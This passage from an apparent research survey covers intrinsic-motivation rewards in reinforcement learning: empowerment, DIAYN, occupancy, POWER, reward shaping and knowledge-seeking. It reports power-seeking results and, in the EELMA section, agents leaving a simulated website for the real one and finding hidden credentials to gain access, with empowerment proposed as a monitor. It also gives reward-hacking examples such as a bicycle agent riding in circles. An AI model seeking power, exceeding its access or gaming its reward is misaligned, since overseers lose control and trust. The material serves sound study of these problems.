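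Leibfried and colleagues point out that a designer can use the result in two ways. The agent can follow the distribution over actions that maximises the mutual information, which in the corner means choosing evenly between the three outcomes. Or the designer can reward the agent for reaching states with high empowerment, which makes it leave the corner. Their own methods add one-step versions of these rewards to a task reward. On simulated robots, this improved performance early in training, and the final scores were competitive with those of other methods.

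In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), Massari, Biehl and colleagues tried a simpler estimate of empowerment. They trained two networks to predict the next observation, but only one received the agent's action as input. The reward was the difference between their prediction errors. A television that changes channels by itself gives no lasting reward, because the action doesn't help predict the picture. The researchers retrained both networks every 128 steps, so the reward changed as the agent learned.

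The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, before an agent succeeded in eight episodes in a row. The curious agent received a bonus for observations that were hard for another network to compress.

| Task | No bonus | Curiosity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Fetch a key, then a ball behind a locked door | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

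Each average comes from ten runs, and a run that never succeeded counts as 10 million steps. The differences on the second task were not statistically significant. The results are some evidence that an empowerment reward can help an agent explore, but the reward is only loosely connected to true empowerment. Even under Massari and colleagues' assumptions, it reflects the information carried by the actions the agent currently takes, not the most information its actions could carry.

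### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Related work replaces single actions with *skills*, which are whole ways of behaving. The best-known method is DIAYN (*Diversity Is All You Need*; Eysenbach, Gupta, Ibarz and Levine, 2019).

1. At the start of each episode, the program picks a skill number $z$ at random and passes it to the policy.
2. At each step, a classifier looks at the current state and guesses which skill the agent is using.
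3. The agent's reward is $\log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$, where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking it in step 1.
4. Training improves the classifier's guesses and the policy's reward. A further bonus for random actions encourages each skill to vary its behaviour.

With four skills, the reward is zero when the classifier gives all four equal probability and 2 bits when it gives the correct one a probability of 1. The agent therefore learns skills that lead to recognisably different states. In the five-room corridor, four skills could each take the agent to a different room and keep it there, which would earn close to the maximum reward without visiting the fifth room.

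The reward resembles $F$, but a skill can react to what happens during the episode, whereas the actions in $n$-step empowerment are fixed in advance. DIAYN also keeps the skill probabilities fixed instead of searching for the best ones. It rewards the agent for making its current skills distinguishable, and the reward for a given skill and state can change as the classifier learns. Massari and colleagues note that the papers on skill discovery they cite don't evaluate such rewards as a way to drive exploration.

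### Using the options as well as having them

An empowered agent can sit still in the middle of a room. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a *maximum occupancy principle* that instead rewards an agent for making varied use of its options. The agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big).$$

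The first term is larger when the agent has more actions available and chooses among them more evenly. The second is larger when the outcome of the chosen action is more random. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. As with empowerment, the value of a state doesn't depend on how often the agent has been there.

Over two steps in the open part of the grid, the agent has 25 possible sequences of moves. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and no discounting, the most it can earn under the occupancy principle is $\log_2 25$, or 4.64 bits, which it gets by choosing at random. Empowerment counts only the 13 cells where those sequences can end. In a room with five buttons that do nothing, pressing them at random earns 2.32 bits per step under the occupancy principle, but the room's empowerment is zero.

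The occupancy principle gives agents a reason to survive, because a dead agent can only ever take one action. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested agents in a four-room world where they had to eat to stay alive. An agent that maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The agent that maximised occupancy explored all four rooms, but headed straight for food when its energy ran low. In a cart-and-pole task, the empowerment agent kept the pole upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side.

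These empowerment agents moved greedily to whichever accessible state had the highest empowerment. The comparison therefore doesn't show how an agent would behave if it planned ahead to maximise its total empowerment.

If $\beta$ is above zero, agents are drawn to randomness itself. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the moves in one room completely random, agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time there. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get food from inside the room.

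### Two buildings with the same empowerment

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that empowerment can misjudge how much control an agent has. One of their diagrams compares two environments where the agent can reach equally many states after any number of steps, but has more freedom to choose its route in one of them.

A small version might have two buildings, each with a left and a right room on each of two floors. The agent starts at the entrance, enters one of the first-floor rooms, then goes up to the second floor and stays there. In the first building, each first-floor room has stairs only to the room directly above it, while in the second building, each has stairs to both second-floor rooms.

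From either entrance, the agent can end up in one of two places after one or more steps, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. Suppose there is one reward in the left room on the first floor and another in the right room on the second floor. The agent can collect both in the second building but only one in the first. Empowerment doesn't measure this difference because it depends only on the final state, not on the path to it.

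Turner and colleagues also object that the horizon $n$ is arbitrary and does not account for the agent's discount factor. In another of their diagrams, the empowerment of a state depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it does not converge as $n$ grows.

Their alternative, POWER, measures an agent's average ability to achieve different goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

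Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return the agent could get under $R$ from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front rescales the result to an average reward per step.

If every room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. At the entrance to the second building, POWER is 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two rooms on each floor. At the entrance to the first building with $\gamma = 0.5$, it is only about 0.62, because the agent must choose between two fixed pairs of rooms. POWER therefore differs between the two buildings in a way that empowerment does not.

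On the grid, POWER and empowerment can rank cells the same way. For an agent that cares almost only about the next step, POWER is about 5/6 in the open and 3/4 in a corner, and one-step empowerment is also higher in the open. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, POWER is almost the same in every cell, because the agent has time to reach the best cell from anywhere.

The objection doesn't rule out empowerment in general. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the information actions carry about whole paths, instead of final states, might meet the objection. Counting paths would give the first building 1 bit and the second 2 bits. POWER also requires choosing a distribution, $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only a reward for being dead, death has the highest POWER.

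POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses only the policies an agent could find.

### Measuring language model agents

A language model agent uses a model to carry out tasks over many steps, for example by browsing websites. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose a way to assess such agents without scoring their success at a task. Their method, EELMA, estimates

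$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\big],$$

where $s_*$ is a later state, a random number of steps ahead. They call this *effective empowerment*. It has no maximum over action distributions, so it measures the influence that the agent's actual choices have on its future. In the earlier example, the owner who never turns off the lamp would have zero effective empowerment.

Song and colleagues give the agents many different goals to produce varied behaviour, but EELMA estimates empowerment from observations and actions alone. A capable agent tends to act differently for different goals and end up in different places, which raises the estimate. An agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, even if that action was a good one.

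EELMA works as follows.

1. A language model turns each observation and action into a vector, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar vectors.
2. One network learns to pick out the observation that really came later from among observations taken from other runs.
3. A second predictor does the same but also knows the agent's action.
4. The estimate is the average difference between the scores that they give to the true later observation.

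As in Massari and colleagues' method, the action counts only to the extent that it improves the prediction.

Song and colleagues could also calculate effective empowerment directly on text versions of a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that both gave the same order. Rewording the observations hardly affected EELMA but made a method based on counting much less accurate. In both games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more task reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

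They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The rank correlation with reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four types of site. There was no clear relationship on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because its tasks required reasoning about prices more than finding the right page. With all sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, though simple measures of variety in an agent's behaviour did worse, at 0.16 or less.

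A high empowerment estimate can also come from useless behaviour. On the simulated Reddit site, one model often left for the real site, which increased its effective empowerment but didn't help with the task. In a test of customer service for shops, where three models solved only 3% to 7% of the tasks, the weaker ones had higher empowerment estimates because they invented invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

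Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining access. They changed one website so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could log in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure shows that the estimate is imprecise. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames.

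Song and colleagues suggest using such estimates to monitor agents for actions that give them more control, without having to list those actions in advance. But more options aren't always more valuable. They note that one strong job offer may be more useful in a salary negotiation than several bad ones. EELMA also doesn't measure influence over what other agents believe or decide. The experiments used effective empowerment only to evaluate agents, not to train them. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for it could encourage agents to game the measure or explore unsafely.

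## Turning a history-dependent reward into a reward on states

The novelty bonus in the corridor is history-dependent only because the state is just the room number. If the designer expands the state to include whatever the reward depends on, the reward becomes a function of the state.

### Carrying the counts along

In the corridor, the enlarged state consists of the current room and the number of visits to each of the five rooms. The table shows two moments from the ten-step walk described earlier.

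| After step | Current room | Visits to rooms 1 to 5 | Bonus for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.58 |

The state that had two different rewards is now split into two states, each with a single reward. The process is still Markov, because the current counts and the next room determine the next counts.

However, the number of enlarged states grows quickly. Starting from room 1, the agent can be in any of 880 after 10 steps and about 18.7 million after 100. It also never returns to the same enlarged state, because the total number of visits rises at every step. Unless the counts reset with each episode, an agent that learned a separate value for each enlarged state could never reuse what it learned, so it has to generalise from states with similar counts.

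The same repair works for other bonuses. For information gain, the designer adds the agent's beliefs to the state. For prediction-error curiosity, the designer adds the model's parameters, and a neural network may have millions of them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that a rule that takes the agent's changing beliefs as an input is a fixed rule on a larger state, even though it may look as if it changes during training.

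### Showing the counts to the policy

In ordinary training, the policy doesn't receive the visit counts used to compute a count bonus, so the same input and move can earn different rewards as the counts change. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) proposes giving the policy the missing numbers as an extra input. The method, SOFE, doesn't change the formula for the bonus. In a 32 × 32 maze, the policy receives a grid of visit counts along with its view of the maze. For an elliptical bonus, it receives the matrix that summarises earlier observations, or just the matrix's diagonal. The researchers expected neural networks to cope better with a larger state than with a drifting reward.

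They tested this in a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions and only the goal gave a task reward. Agents without a bonus never reached it during training. With a count bonus, three learning algorithms scored close to the maximum, but only when the policy received the counts as input. Even the algorithm with a memory, which could in principle have learned to keep the counts itself, needed them as input. In another test, with a new maze in every episode, an agent with an elliptical bonus reached the goal consistently only with SOFE.

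A comparison with DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and another to do the task, gave less clear results. It used DeepSea, an *N* × *N* grid where the agent moves down one row per step and must go right every time to reach the goal. On the largest grid, random moves would succeed roughly once in a billion episodes. The table gives average scores for three learning algorithms, and the best possible score is 0.99.

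| Grid size | A2C, DeRL | A2C, SOFE | PPO, DeRL | PPO, SOFE | DQN, DeRL | DQN, SOFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that SOFE does better on the harder grids, but this holds only with DQN. With A2C, SOFE mostly did worse, and with PPO the results were mixed. Many of the standard deviations were above 0.2.

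They also gave trained agents false counts that marked every square except one as visited, and the agents headed for that square. This suggests that the policies had learned to use the counts to find unvisited places. A policy without the counts could do this only by remembering where it had been.

### Keeping two sets of values

Making a bonus state-based doesn't make it harmless. A SOFE agent that receives both rewards still maximises their sum, so it may give up task reward for the bonus. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, keep the two apart. Their agent learns $Q(s,a)$, the task reward it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and separately $U(s,a)$, the exploration reward it expects. It then chooses the action that maximises

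$$Q(s,a) + \kappa\, U(s,a).$$

Setting $\kappa$ to zero turns off exploration immediately. An agent that learns a single value from the sum of the rewards can't do this. If it learned the value of room 3 while the bonus there was high, that value stays too high until the agent has returned often enough to correct it.

Morere and Ramos compared the two approaches on a 5 × 5 grid where a taxi earns 1 for delivering a passenger and loses 0.1 for picking up or dropping off in the wrong place. Both agents used the same count-based bonus. Exploration stopped once an agent had scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row, and both agents reached that point in nine out of ten runs. The agent with separate values took 111 episodes on average, and the single-value agent took 242. After exploration stopped, the agent with separate values averaged 0.08 and the single-value agent averaged −33.26. The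 comparison may be unfair to the single-value agent. In a similar test on another small grid, the researchers froze learning when exploration stopped, so that agent could not unlearn its old bonuses.

Separate values don't remove the drift in the exploration reward, because $U$ still has to track a shrinking bonus. A designer could therefore combine separate values with SOFE.

### The whole history as the state

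Visit counts leave out much of what an agent has learned. A *Bayes-adaptive decision process* includes all of it by defining the state as the agent's physical state together with its entire history. As in the eight-box example, the agent updates a probability for each world it might be in. A policy specifies an action after every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The optimal policy explores as well as possible given the agent's initial beliefs.

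Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, use the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating yields 21 per step. Moving to a nearby bush, or back, costs 5. There's a 10% chance that eating at the bush yields 150 per step, and otherwise it yields nothing. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying on the weed is worth $21/0.05 = 420$. Trying the bush once is worth

$$-5 + 0.95\,\big(0.1 \times 3000 + 0.9 \times 374\big) \approx 600,$$

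where 3,000 is the value of eating at a good bush forever, and 374 is the value of finding nothing and going back. The caterpillar should therefore explore, even without a curiosity bonus. But an agent that compared only fixed plans would value "always eat at the bush" at 280 and stay on the weed. Many common learning algorithms make this mistake because they don't take into account that they will learn from what they find. An exploration bonus can compensate for it.

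Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a physical state $s$ and history $h$ into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}.$$

Here $h_0$ is the history at the start. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's position would be worth if it hadn't learned anything. The *value of information* is how much its experience has changed that value. The weed has an opportunity value of 600. If the caterpillar returns there after finding the bush empty, its total value is 420, so its information is worth −180. If it has found food in the bush, the information is worth 2,245. The expected value of the information is 62.5, so learning about the bush helps on average, although this definition counts bad news as a loss.

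They use the split to classify bonuses, and put count bonuses, prediction error, information gain and skill discovery in one category because they all reward the agent for collecting information and don't measure which positions are good. These bonuses mislead the agent when the quantity they measure doesn't match useful information, as in the noisy TV problem. A count bonus also misleads the agent if a television has endless new channels, and information gain does if most facts are irrelevant to the task.

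Empowerment falls in a different category. Lidayan and colleagues write the information that an action carries into the next state as

$$I(A;S') = H(A) - H(A \mid S').$$

They interpret the first term as encouraging the agent to try a variety of actions and so gain information. The second lowers the reward when the action can't be inferred from its result, for example after a predator has caught the agent, so it marks positions with a low opportunity value. This would explain why empowered agents in Mohamed and Rezende's experiments barricaded themselves against flowing lava, even in a small corner. But their interpretation of the first term fits true empowerment poorly, because a state's empowerment doesn't rise as the agent collects information.

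### A bonus that the agent pays back

Rewards for progress can backfire even without curiosity. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the rewards repeatedly.

The standard solution, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, is *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state a score $\Phi$, called its potential, and adds

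$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Riding towards the goal earns a reward, but riding away costs about as much. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the whole history, so that it can also score what the agent has learned.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ in the corridor, and let $\Phi$ be the number of different rooms the agent has visited. The agent starts in room 1 with $\Phi = 1$ and walks right.

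| Step | $\Phi$ before | $\Phi$ after | Shaping reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| All later steps | 5 | 5 | −0.5 each | −3.28 in total |

The total is −1. An agent that never leaves room 1 gets −0.1 at every step, which also adds up to −1. In general, when we add up the rewards over $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

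$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\big) = -\Phi_0 + (\gamma\Phi_1 - \gamma\Phi_1) + \dots + \gamma^T \Phi_T = \gamma^T \Phi_T - \Phi_0.$$

If $\Phi$ is bounded, $\gamma^T \Phi_T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, leaving a total shaping reward of $-\Phi_0$, which the agent can't affect. Later shaping rewards cancel whatever the agent gains by exploring now. Shaping can help a learner that plans badly, but it gives a perfect planner no additional reason to explore.

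### The two theorems

Lidayan and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a bonus preserves the optimal learning algorithm in every Bayes-adaptive process if and only if it has the form $\gamma\Phi(h') - \Phi(h)$ for some potential $\Phi$ over histories.

The telescoping sum proves the "if" part, but the proof assumes without argument that the discounted final potential vanishes. Without that condition, a designer could write any bonus in this form by choosing each potential to fit the previous one, so having this form would guarantee nothing.

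To prove the "only if" part, Lidayan and colleagues suppose that a bonus departs from the potential form by some amount $\Delta$ in favour of one action. They then construct a world where another action earns $\Delta/2$ more task reward. With the bonus, the worse action earns $\Delta/2$ more in total. Every bonus without the potential form therefore favours a worse action in some world, but it may be harmless in a particular one. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that within a given non-trivial environment there are safe bonuses that standard potential-based methods can't express.

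The first theorem applies directly to systems that search for good learning algorithms. Ordinary training instead searches for one good policy to use in every episode, and each episode ends before $\gamma^T\Phi_T$ vanishes. A policy that raises the potential during the episode therefore keeps some advantage.

The second theorem deals with this case. It requires a potential that is bounded and never decreases during training. Let $\pi'_t$ be a policy that maximises the shaped return at training step $t$, and let $\pi^*$ be optimal for the task alone. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a step $H$ such that

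$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'_t}[G] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[G] - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > H.$$

A quantity that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually level off, after which the policy can gain almost nothing by raising it. In the corridor, $\Phi$ stays at 5 once the agent has seen every room, and every policy gets the same −0.5 per step. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, since otherwise an agent could avoid some of these penalties by ending an episode early. If an episode ends early, the designer has to add the remaining shaping rewards to its last step. The theorem doesn't give the time the potential will take to level off.

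### Bandits, levers and a car

Lidayan and colleagues tested the first theorem on a game with two slot-machine arms and ten pulls. One arm, chosen at random, paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An outer algorithm trained a neural network to play such games. Without shaping, the network gradually learned not to try the second arm too often. They then set the potential to the number of times the network had pulled the first arm that paid out. With this shaping, the network reduced its losses sooner and still learned the best strategy. When they used the same number directly as a reward, the network stuck with the first winning arm even when later pulls suggested it was the bad one, and it never reached the best result.

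A second test had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 per pull. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the correct one. Other agents instead received a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. Using natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers gives a bonus of 23 per step, more than twice the reward from the correct lever. These agents kept switching between the correct lever and others.

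The third test was Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed by first driving up the opposite slope. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps.

| Added reward | Result over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley | The agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| Shaping, with current distance as the potential | The agent reached the goal but learned no faster than without a bonus |
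| Shaping, with the greatest distance so far as the potential | The agent learned to reach the goal sooner |

Current distance falls whenever the car rolls back, so rewarding it penalizes the swing the car needs. The greatest distance so far never falls and is bounded by the size of the valley, so it meets the conditions of the second theorem.

### Converting curiosity

Prediction error doesn't meet these conditions, because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues therefore replace it with two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar the current state is, using a model that stays fixed during each episode. The other is the best accuracy the agent's forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. This accuracy can't keep rising while the agent watches random channels.

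They tried this in a row of eight states with a reward at the far end and a noisy television near the start. An agent with a strong enough curiosity bonus reliably ended up watching television and got almost no task reward. With the converted bonus, the agent learned to collect the reward and found it sooner than it did without a bonus. Its faster learning is weaker evidence than its final policy, because the researchers wrote the fixed model by hand and made its errors largest in the four states at the rewarding end. The first potential therefore pointed towards the reward.

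Other conversions have run into problems in larger environments. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends shaping to arbitrary intrinsic rewards by subtracting, at the end of the episode, all the intrinsic reward the agent has received. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent learns doesn't lose its value when an episode ends. The subtraction also has to make up for discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires subtracting about 23,000 at the end.

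Forbes and colleagues tested this method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, along with one that subtracts bonuses after a delay and one that gradually reduces their weight to zero. None beat plain random network distillation, but their own method, ADOPS, did. ADOPS changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best for the task. However, its guarantee applies to an ideal version that uses the true values of actions, which an agent in training can only estimate.

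### Temporary and permanent effects

Most researchers add bonuses to the task reward without converting them into rewards on states. An information-gain bonus added this way eventually runs out if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, because the expected total gain can't exceed that uncertainty. An agent with three bits to learn and a bonus of $\beta$ per bit will therefore give up at most $3\beta$ of expected task reward.

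A count bonus also fades if the world has a limited number of states and the agent keeps visiting all of them. If the agent can always find new states, the bonus may never fade. Lidayan and colleagues list count-based rewards among the natural candidates for their second theorem, but the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ doesn't qualify as it stands, because its sum over $N$ visits grows without limit, like $2\sqrt{N}$.

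Bonuses for prediction error and empowerment can change the best policy, and the change does not wear off with experience. Suppose room 5 of the corridor gives a task reward of 1 per step, and the television in room 3 gives 3.32 bits of surprise. If the bonus is worth more than about 0.30 per bit, the best long-run policy is to watch television. Without the television, an empowerment bonus of more than about 1.71 per bit would keep the agent out of room 5, where it has 1 bit of empowerment instead of 1.58.

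Even a fading bonus can do permanent damage if the agent can't undo what it did to earn it. Suppose room 5 gives a task reward of only 0.05 per step, and a one-way door leads from it to an empty cellar. After 10,000 visits to room 5, the count bonus there is about 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying has a discounted return of about 0.6, while the first step into the cellar alone earns a bonus of 1. The agent goes through the door and loses the task reward forever. If the bonus were a shaping reward based on the number of rooms visited, its discounted total would be −5 whether the agent stayed or left, so the agent would stay for the task reward.

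## What a capable agent would do to maximise novelty or knowledge

An agent that values one of these rewards for its own sake and is very good at earning it might still learn less about its world than it could have. Viteri and colleagues show this with a small machine that has an alarm and a display.

### An alarm and a display

The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or it never rings. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to a ring at the first opportunity, 1/8 to a ring at the second, and so on. Its first move is a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. If it *inspects*, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays dark from then on. If it *plays*, the machine doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on and responds to every button press with a digit determined by the button and a random colour.

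After the first move, display steps alternate with alarm steps. On alarm steps, the agent can hear whether the alarm is ringing, in either mode. The agent knows from the start how the display works, so it can't learn anything from the display.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether someone could use one agent's record of actions and observations to forge the record the other agent would have produced. The forger can use random numbers and wait for a longer record, but doesn't know how the alarm is set.

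An inspecting agent's record is enough to forge a playing agent's. The forger copies the alarm steps and generates the digits and colours from the known rule. The reverse doesn't work, because the forger has to fill in the answer that the playing agent never got. A long silence doesn't settle that answer, since the alarm may still ring after a million silent steps. Whatever method the forger uses, some setting of the alarm makes the forged answer wrong at least half the time. If the agent inspects with probability $s$, the smallest possible worst-case error is $(1-s)/2$. By this test, always inspecting is strictly better than any other policy.

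### Which rewards favour inspection

The table shows how many bits of surprise and of information about the alarm the agent can expect at each step.

| Step | Surprise, inspecting | Surprise, playing | Information, inspecting | Information, playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First display step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm step | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second display step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
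| Second alarm step | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| All later steps | 0.25 | no limit | 0.25 | 0.70 |

An agent that maximises surprise will play at any discount factor between 0 and 1. The first move gives 2 bits whether it plays or inspects, because the answer from inspecting comes with a random colour. After that, the display gives the playing agent another bit each time. The alarm also surprises the playing agent more, because the agent knows less about when to expect a ring.

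An agent that maximises information gain will inspect at any discount factor below 1, because both choices yield 2 bits in total but inspecting yields them sooner. Without discounting, the agent is indifferent. The worst-case test is stricter than this reward. After ten steps without a ring, an agent that plays sees only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarm will ring later, so on average it has little left to learn.

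The count bonus treats the four combinations of digit and colour as four possible observations. An inspecting agent almost always sees the same blank reading, so its bonuses total at most 16.6 over 64 steps. An agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons gets about 24. Viteri and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest total bonus over any fixed number of steps from 64 upwards never inspects. Over unlimited time, every policy's total is infinite and its average per step is zero, so all policies tie on both measures.

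Empowerment is 1 bit at every other step while the display is on and zero while it is dark. An agent that maximises empowerment will play, whether it discounts future steps by any factor below 1 or maximises the long-run average. It gives up the answer about the alarm to keep control of a digit that affects nothing else.

Three other rewards fail in separate worlds with only a few states, where one action reveals an unknown fact about the world's rules.

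- Under the maximum occupancy principle, the agent can read the fact, which has one certain outcome, or take a noisy action with two equally likely outcomes. The reward is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the best policy reads the fact only a third of the time.
- DIAYN trains two skills that have to end up in different states. At most one of them can read the fact, so an agent that picks a skill at random reads it at most half the time.
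- A reward for spreading visits evenly over states makes the agent always choose a random move. Reading the fact would always take it to the same state.

In these three worlds, the agent can't go back, so a missed fact stays missed.

### Three facts in stages or four at once

Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs doesn't always solve the problem. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the agent wants to know four independent bits, which gives 16 equally likely worlds. Its first move can either reveal all four bits at once, or reveal three of them one at a time and make the fourth impossible to learn.

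Let $q(w)$ be the agent's probability for world $w$ before an observation, and $p(w)$ its probability afterwards. Besides information gain, the designer could reward any of these measures of how far the beliefs have moved:

$$\text{Brier: } \sum_w (p-q)^2, \qquad \text{absolute: } \sum_w |p-q|, \qquad \text{Hellinger: } \sum_w (\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2.$$

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed the absolute and Hellinger versions in 2013 as rewards for knowledge-seeking agents. The table shows the total rewards without discounting.

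| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The absolute reward is 1 each time the agent rules out half the remaining worlds, however many are left, so learning three bits in stages earns 3. Learning everything at once earns at most 2, because that is the most the probabilities can change in total in a single step. The agent therefore prefers learning three bits in stages to learning everything at once. With either the absolute or the Hellinger reward, it prefers the three bits whenever the discount factor is 0.9 or higher, but it prefers inspection in the alarm example.

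Information gain avoids this because its expected total depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the start and the end. The Brier reward has the same property, but it uses a different score for the agent's beliefs.

### When information gain succeeds

Viteri and colleagues prove that a better explorer earns a strictly higher undiscounted total of either information gain or the Brier reward. One policy explores better than another if its record can substitute for the other's but not the reverse. The result requires that there be finitely many possible actions, observations and worlds, and that the agent start by giving every world a positive probability. If some policy's record can substitute for every other policy's, only policies with this property maximise the total.

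The proof relies on a small average error also limiting the worst-case error. Suppose the least likely possible world has a probability of 1/16. If a forged record has an average error of 0.001, its error in any one world can't exceed 0.016, because every world contributes at least a sixteenth of its error to the average. The alarm has infinitely many possible settings with ever smaller probabilities, so no such limit exists. The result extends to some infinite sets of worlds, but only under further conditions.

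Even then, the agent may not be able to learn everything. If its first move lets it read either of two bits but never both, no single policy can gather all the information that the other policies would. The choice of reward can only affect how the agent trades one bit off against the other.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that favours the better explorer in any set of worlds. It adds up how badly a policy's record imitates other policies' records. No program can compute this score for every policy, because it would have to assess a policy that reads a fact only if some other program finishes running, which would mean solving the halting problem.

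Viteri and colleagues tested simplified versions on 22 small sets of worlds. For each set, they computed the best five-step policy under several rewards, then checked whether that policy's record could imitate six shorter reference records with an error of at most 0.02. Information gain succeeded in 8 sets, the Brier reward in 10, pseudo-counts in 5 and random actions in 4. Two scores that directly measure imitation succeeded in 14 and 16. But they designed this comparison after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark, with a criterion fixed beforehand, their score tied with the Brier reward five times and lost to it five times.

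The experiments involved no training. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed throughout the research, including to the proofs, experiments and interpretation of results. They wrote versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formula, but not that the formula matches the reward other researchers use.

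### Agents that can rewrite their own inputs

The alarm agent can choose what to observe, but it can't falsify its observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered agents that can do so with a "delusion box", which runs any program the agent gives it to change what the agent observes.

They compare four ideal agents with unlimited computing power.

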